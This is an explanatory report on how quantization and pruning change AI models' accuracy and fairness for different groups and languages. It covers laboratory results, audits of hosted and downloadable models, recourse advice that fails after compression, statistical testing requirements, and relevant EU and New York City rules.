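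In the main tests, 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest were reduced to 4, an average of 11.2 bits per weight. This made the protected model nearly three times the size of the 4-bit model it was compared with. An ordinary 8-bit model is a fairer comparison, though it is still smaller than the protected one. The table gives each model's score for detecting toxic comments that mention social groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

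| Model | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | Ordinary 8 bits | Protected, 11.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.487 | 0.412 | 0.483 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

Protection recovered most of Gemma's loss, but the smaller 8-bit model recovered more, and even the original Gemma did no better than chance. For Llama, all the differences were small. With only 20% of its weights protected, for an average of 6.4 bits per weight, Llama still scored 0.743, though its accuracy on a safety test fell by about two points.

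A reversed version of the test provides better evidence that the choice of weights matters. The researchers again kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, but chose those that mattered most for ordinary text prediction and least for fairness. Fairness was then worse than with AWQ alone. The two protected versions use the same number of bits, so size can't explain the difference in fairness between them.

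It is unclear how much the method reduces Llama's general ability. Another AI model compared Llama's answers with those of an older OpenAI model and preferred Llama's 66.8% of the time before compression, 72.1% after AWQ and 74.4% with protection. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so this test may be too imprecise to detect a small loss.

Some of the safety results are also hard to attribute to protecting weights. The original Llama responded safely to 15.2% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 9.6% after AWQ and 66.1% with protected weights. Keeping weights at their original values should make the compressed model behave more like the original, but its safe share was 51 points higher than the original's. Over half of the original's Korean responses were irrelevant or unintelligible, so the safe share also depends on how often the model gives a usable response.

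### Groups and measures outside the design

Most of these methods require someone to name the groups in advance. Constrained fine-tuning needs a group label for every training image, and the language methods need sentence pairs about each group. Distillation and adjusting the thresholds of a pruned image classifier don't require naming groups in advance. The language methods calibrate on English pairs, so they may not protect speakers of other languages.

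A compression method can reduce stereotyping of some groups but increase it for others. Fair-GPTQ used sentence pairs about gender, race, religion and occupation. On BBQ questions where the text gives the answer, it lowered OPT's stereotype score from 10.9 to 4.2 for nationality and from 5.9 to 1.7 for religion, but raised it for disability and race. Applying the method only to the lowest tenth of Mistral 7B Instruct's layers raised the model's UnQover score by 2 points on questions about religion and lowered it by 14 on questions about race.

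Gains also tend to be larger when the calibration data come from the test itself. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Fair-GPTQ lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 0.9 points when calibrated on StereoSet and by 4.7 when calibrated on CrowS-Pairs. The 4.7-point drop doesn't show how the model would treat new sentences. But calibrating on CrowS-Pairs also increased the gain on UnQover from 1.8 to 7.3 points, so part of the benefit carried over to different questions.

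A model can also score higher on UnQover just by answering "unknown" more readily, a change that Paxton and colleagues found in some quantized models. To rule this out, developers also need to test models on questions whose answers are in the text, as Proskurina and colleagues did for OPT quantized with Fair-GPTQ.

The language models in these trials had at most 13 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. Quantization usually harms larger models less, so there may be less damage to repair. Fair-GPTQ's penalties could still change a large model's behavior, because they act on group differences that exist before any rounding.

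## Evidence from systems in use, and testing before release

In the laboratory experiments described so far, researchers had both the original model and the compressed one. People who use a model through an online service, or download it from a public library, usually have only one version and may not know how it was compressed. Researchers have done three audits, covering hosted models, downloadable files and the records that come with those files. They found hosted models that differed from the originals and a few files that did not work. None of the audits measured errors by demographic group or language, so they can't show whether compression hurt one group of users more than another.

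### Hosted models

Several companies may handle a model before it reaches a user. Moonshot AI's model cards for *Kimi K2.6* and the later Kimi K3 list 4-bit weights as the native format. VESSL AI made and evaluated its own quantized version of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*. Other companies then run such models on their own computers and sell access.

Moonshot released a tool for checking these hosts with Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Users can compare a host's scores with Moonshot's own, such as 98.4 on a mathematics competition and 91.0 on reading text in images. Each score covers a whole benchmark, with no breakdown by language.

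Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, from nine companies. They sent the same prompts to each host and to the weights that Meta had published, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each. Their test lines up two answers and counts the positions at which the characters match. It then calculates

distance = match rate within Meta's answers + match rate within the host's answers − 2 × match rate between the two

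If the host runs the same model, all three rates should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If two of Meta's answers typically match at 30% of positions, two of the host's at 34%, and one from each at 26%, the distance is 0.12.

Eleven of the 31 versions failed, including all four from Perplexity. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But a failed test doesn't show that a host had quantized the model, because fine-tuning or different settings can also change the answers. Together AI, the only one of the nine companies to disclose quantization, passed every test. The paper states that one of its authors co-founded Together AI. *DiFR* (2025) also found differences between hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, and attributes much of the divergence at two of them to an older prompt format.

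Gao and colleagues' audit included a set of 25 prompts from Wikipedia articles in five languages, but the published results combine the languages, so they don't show whether any one language did worse. A single score can hide such differences even when the set is larger. *Token Arena* (2026) compares each host's word probabilities with those of the developer's own service on 1,024 prompts, and labels a host "faithful" if it scores at least 99.5 out of 100. If the score were a plain average over prompts, a host could score 60 on ten prompts in one language and 100 on all the other prompts, and still get 99.6 overall.

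### Downloaded files

Many people run quantized models on their own computers. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, 291 of them quantized, on programming tasks. Seven files each solved at most 6 of 164 tasks, although higher-bit versions of the same models worked. All seven were among the 48 files that stored models of at most 4 billion weights at roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight.

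Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so those files were not corrupt. The usual cause was quantization without calibration data. For a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder, adding calibration data at the lowest precision raised the score from 0 to between 106 and 113 tasks. Yet a model half that size still worked after the same uncalibrated quantization, so developers can't tell from the quantization method alone whether a file will work.

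Ollama was still distributing the five files in October 2026, two months after the tests. A 15-task check that takes about 30 seconds per file would have flagged them, but it covers only Python programming and could not detect a few points of extra error in one language. If a model that can barely write code can stay in an official library for months, a smaller loss for one group of users could easily go unnoticed.

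Outsiders also struggle to find out how a file was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They could retrieve the source weights and any calibration data for 148, but none of the collections recorded the full software settings. For four that disclosed most of the details, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After working out the missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One of those settings changed perplexity by only 0.06%, so a file that nobody can reproduce isn't necessarily worse. But a test of a rebuilt model may not apply exactly to the file people download.

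### Advice that stops working after quantization

Some decision systems offer recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that paying off $2,000 of debt would lead to approval. If the lender calculates this advice with the original model but makes decisions with a quantized one, the applicant could pay off the debt and still be rejected.

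In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how often such advice would fail on public data sets. Nobody received or followed the advice in this laboratory study. For each person, a program looked for the smallest change that would get a favorable decision from the original model, while keeping traits such as age fixed. The researchers then checked whether the quantized model would give the same decision. Their method trains the quantized model to keep the favorable decisions.

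| Data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 4 bits throughout | Advice fails, 4 bits throughout | Advice fails, mixed precision | Advice fails, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (Adult) | 85.8% | 85.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| German Credit | 77.2% | 77.0% | 14.1% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 68.5% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% |

Mixed precision gives some layers more bits than others. None of the methods changed accuracy much, but when every layer used 4 bits, about one in six or seven pieces of advice stopped working.

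Advice is fragile because the smallest change that works puts a person just past the decision boundary. Suppose the original model's approval score exceeds its rejection score by m, and quantization changes each score by at most ε. In the worst case, the approval score falls by ε and the rejection score rises by ε, so the lead shrinks by 2ε. The advice is sure to still work if m is more than 2ε. With ε at 0.2, a lead of 0.5 is safe, but a lead of 0.3 could become −0.1. On the income data with mixed precision, 71% of the advice met this condition and none of it failed, while 42% of the rest failed.

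The results by sex come from the income data, not the credit data:

| | Women | Men | Difference | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice fails, mixed precision | 13.2% | 11.8% | 1.4 points | 1.12 |
| Advice fails, their method | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.9 points | 1.16 |

Advice failed slightly more often for women. The new method roughly halved the failures for both sexes and narrowed the difference in percentage points, but not the ratio. With mixed precision, each sex's failure rate typically varied by about one point between training runs, so a difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence of unequal harm. On the reoffending data, advice failed for 15.1% of Black defendants and 12.4% of White defendants. This difference is larger but also noisier.

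A second breakdown in the paper gives failure rates of 12.8% and 14.3% for two unnamed groups in the income data. Both exceed the overall rate of 12.1%, which would be impossible if the two groups made up the whole test set and all the figures came from the same models. This is another reason to treat the group results cautiously.

The quantization methods in the table also involve further training, which can invalidate advice even without compression, so the failure rates combine the effects of quantization and retraining. A lender can avoid most of the problem by calculating advice with the quantized model that will make the decision. That doesn't help people who received advice before the lender switched models, so the lender should check old advice against the new model.

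### Measuring agreement by group

A more general check measures how often the compressed model gives the same answer as the original. Kamal and Talbert do this by calculating the compressed model's accuracy with the original's predictions as the right answers. On the COMPAS data, quantized networks gave the same prediction as the originals for 89.6% of people, and pruned networks did for 74.0%. On records of trauma patients, the figures were 96.0% and 92.4%.

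To look for changes within groups, they count how many people in each group each model assigns to each outcome. Here are the counts from one quantized network, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 605 | 2,698 |
| Original predicts reoffending | 238 (39.3%) | 1,426 (52.9%) |
| Quantized network predicts reoffending | 213 (35.2%) | 1,391 (51.6%) |

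The predicted rate fell by 4.1 points for women and 1.3 for men. Kamal and Talbert used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain, to assess such changes. They repeated the experiment ten times. In the combined test for all the groups in a category, quantized networks changed significantly in one run for race, one for sex and three for age. Pruned networks changed significantly in nine or ten runs for every category.

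This test treats the two models' predictions as if they came from different people, which makes it much less sensitive. For the women in the table, it gives a probability of about 15% that chance alone would produce a change this large. A paired test uses only the people whose predictions changed. If about 10% of the women's predictions changed, the average rate for quantized networks on this data, then roughly 63 changed, 44 in one direction and 19 in the other. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. Many of the runs without a significant result could therefore have included real changes.

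Agreement between the two models also doesn't show which one is right. The quantized network predicted reoffending for fewer women, which could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cases. A developer who knows the true outcomes should count both kinds of error.

### How many cases a test needs

Differences between groups are harder to measure than overall accuracy. Kamal and Talbert used one set of people in the COMPAS data to estimate results on another set. Their estimates of overall accuracy were typically within 2% of the actual figure, but their estimates of the quantized network's bias by sex were off by an average of 70%.

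Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in a group's error rate from 5% to 7%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the developer tests the two models on different people, the number needed for each model is about

7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

The 7.85 comes from the two percentages in the standard, and the brackets contain the random variation in each error rate.

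Testing both models on the same people removes much of that variation, because most cases get the same answer from both. Suppose 3% of the answers become wrong and 1% become right, which also raises the error rate by two points. The number needed is then about

7.85 × [0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 780

The saving depends on how many answers change. If 5% become wrong and 3% become right, the error rate still rises by two points, but the developer needs about 1,560 cases. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a randomly chosen test set has to be 100 times as large:

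| Test | Cases from the group | Random test set |
|---|---|---|
| Different people for each model | 2,200 per model | 220,000 per model |
| Same people, 4% of answers change | 780 | 78,000 |
| Same people, 8% of answers change | 1,560 | 156,000 |

Few developers can label 78,000 cases, so most have to collect extra cases from small groups. They should then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall average.

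Many published tests are much smaller. The German Credit test set has 300 people in total. With 200 cases from a group and 4% of answers changing, the 95% interval around the change in error would be about ±2.8 points, so a measured change of zero would not rule out a two-point rise. Even with 780 cases, the interval around a measured two-point rise would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

Testing many groups further increases the number of cases needed. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across 20 groups takes about 1,500 paired cases per group instead of 780.

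### What to test before release

Developers should test the exact file they plan to release, with the software and prompt format that users will have. Patodiya found two files of another programming model that solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks because they lacked the model's prompt format. With the right format, the same files solved 98 and 101. A developer can record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so others can confirm they have the tested version. A company that hosts the model should repeat the test when it changes the compression or the software.

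The original and compressed models should answer the same questions, and the developer should publish each group's error rate for both, with a confidence interval for the change. It helps to decide beforehand how large a rise is acceptable, and to release the compressed model only if the top of every group's interval is below that limit. Requiring only that no rise be statistically significant would make small tests easier to pass, because a rise is less likely to reach significance when there are few cases.

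Some affected groups will have no label. To find them, a developer can collect the cases whose answers changed after compression and check what they have in common, such as a dialect, a camera type or slanted handwriting. Compression-identified exemplars can be used the same way when several versions of each model are available. Some patterns will appear by chance in any large set of changed answers, so the developer should search for groups in one half of the test set and measure their errors in the other half.

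### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Providers of these systems must document each system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe performance for those groups.

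The Act has no separate rule for compression. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Quantization that a provider planned and assessed from the start would not count. Quantization added later could count if it made the system less accurate, and the provider would have to test the new version to know whether it had. A bank that modified another company's system in this way could take on the provider's duties.

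These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's current text gives the dates that apply.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have had the tools audited for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, but doesn't measure its accuracy. A compressed tool could therefore pass while making many more mistakes about one group, as long as it still selected similar shares of each group.

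### The case for compression

Compression can also help the groups that lose the most accuracy from it. Someone with a cheap phone and an unreliable internet connection may have to choose between a compressed model and no model. A model that makes more errors in that person's language can still be useful if the person knows its limits.

The alternative to a compressed model may also be a smaller model at full precision. Soualhi's tests of Google's Gemma 4 models allow this comparison. The larger model, E4B, takes up less memory at 4 bits than the smaller one, E2B, at 16 bits, because it has at most about twice as many weights and each takes up about a quarter as much space.

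In Swahili, the 4-bit E4B still scored 6.1 points higher than the uncompressed E2B. A Swahili speaker with limited memory would therefore do better with the compressed model, even though compression widened the gap between Swahili and English. In Arabic, compression lowered E4B's accuracy so much that it scored almost the same as the uncompressed E2B.

This argument is weaker when a company tries to save money by replacing a model that people already use. Those users lose accuracy and gain nothing unless the company also lowers the price or improves the service. The argument is weaker still for lending or hiring, where the company saves money but the errors affect applicants, who didn't choose the model. The need for a small model also doesn't justify making one carelessly. If calibration data in more languages would reduce a group's errors at the same file size, leaving it out doesn't make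 the model available to more people.
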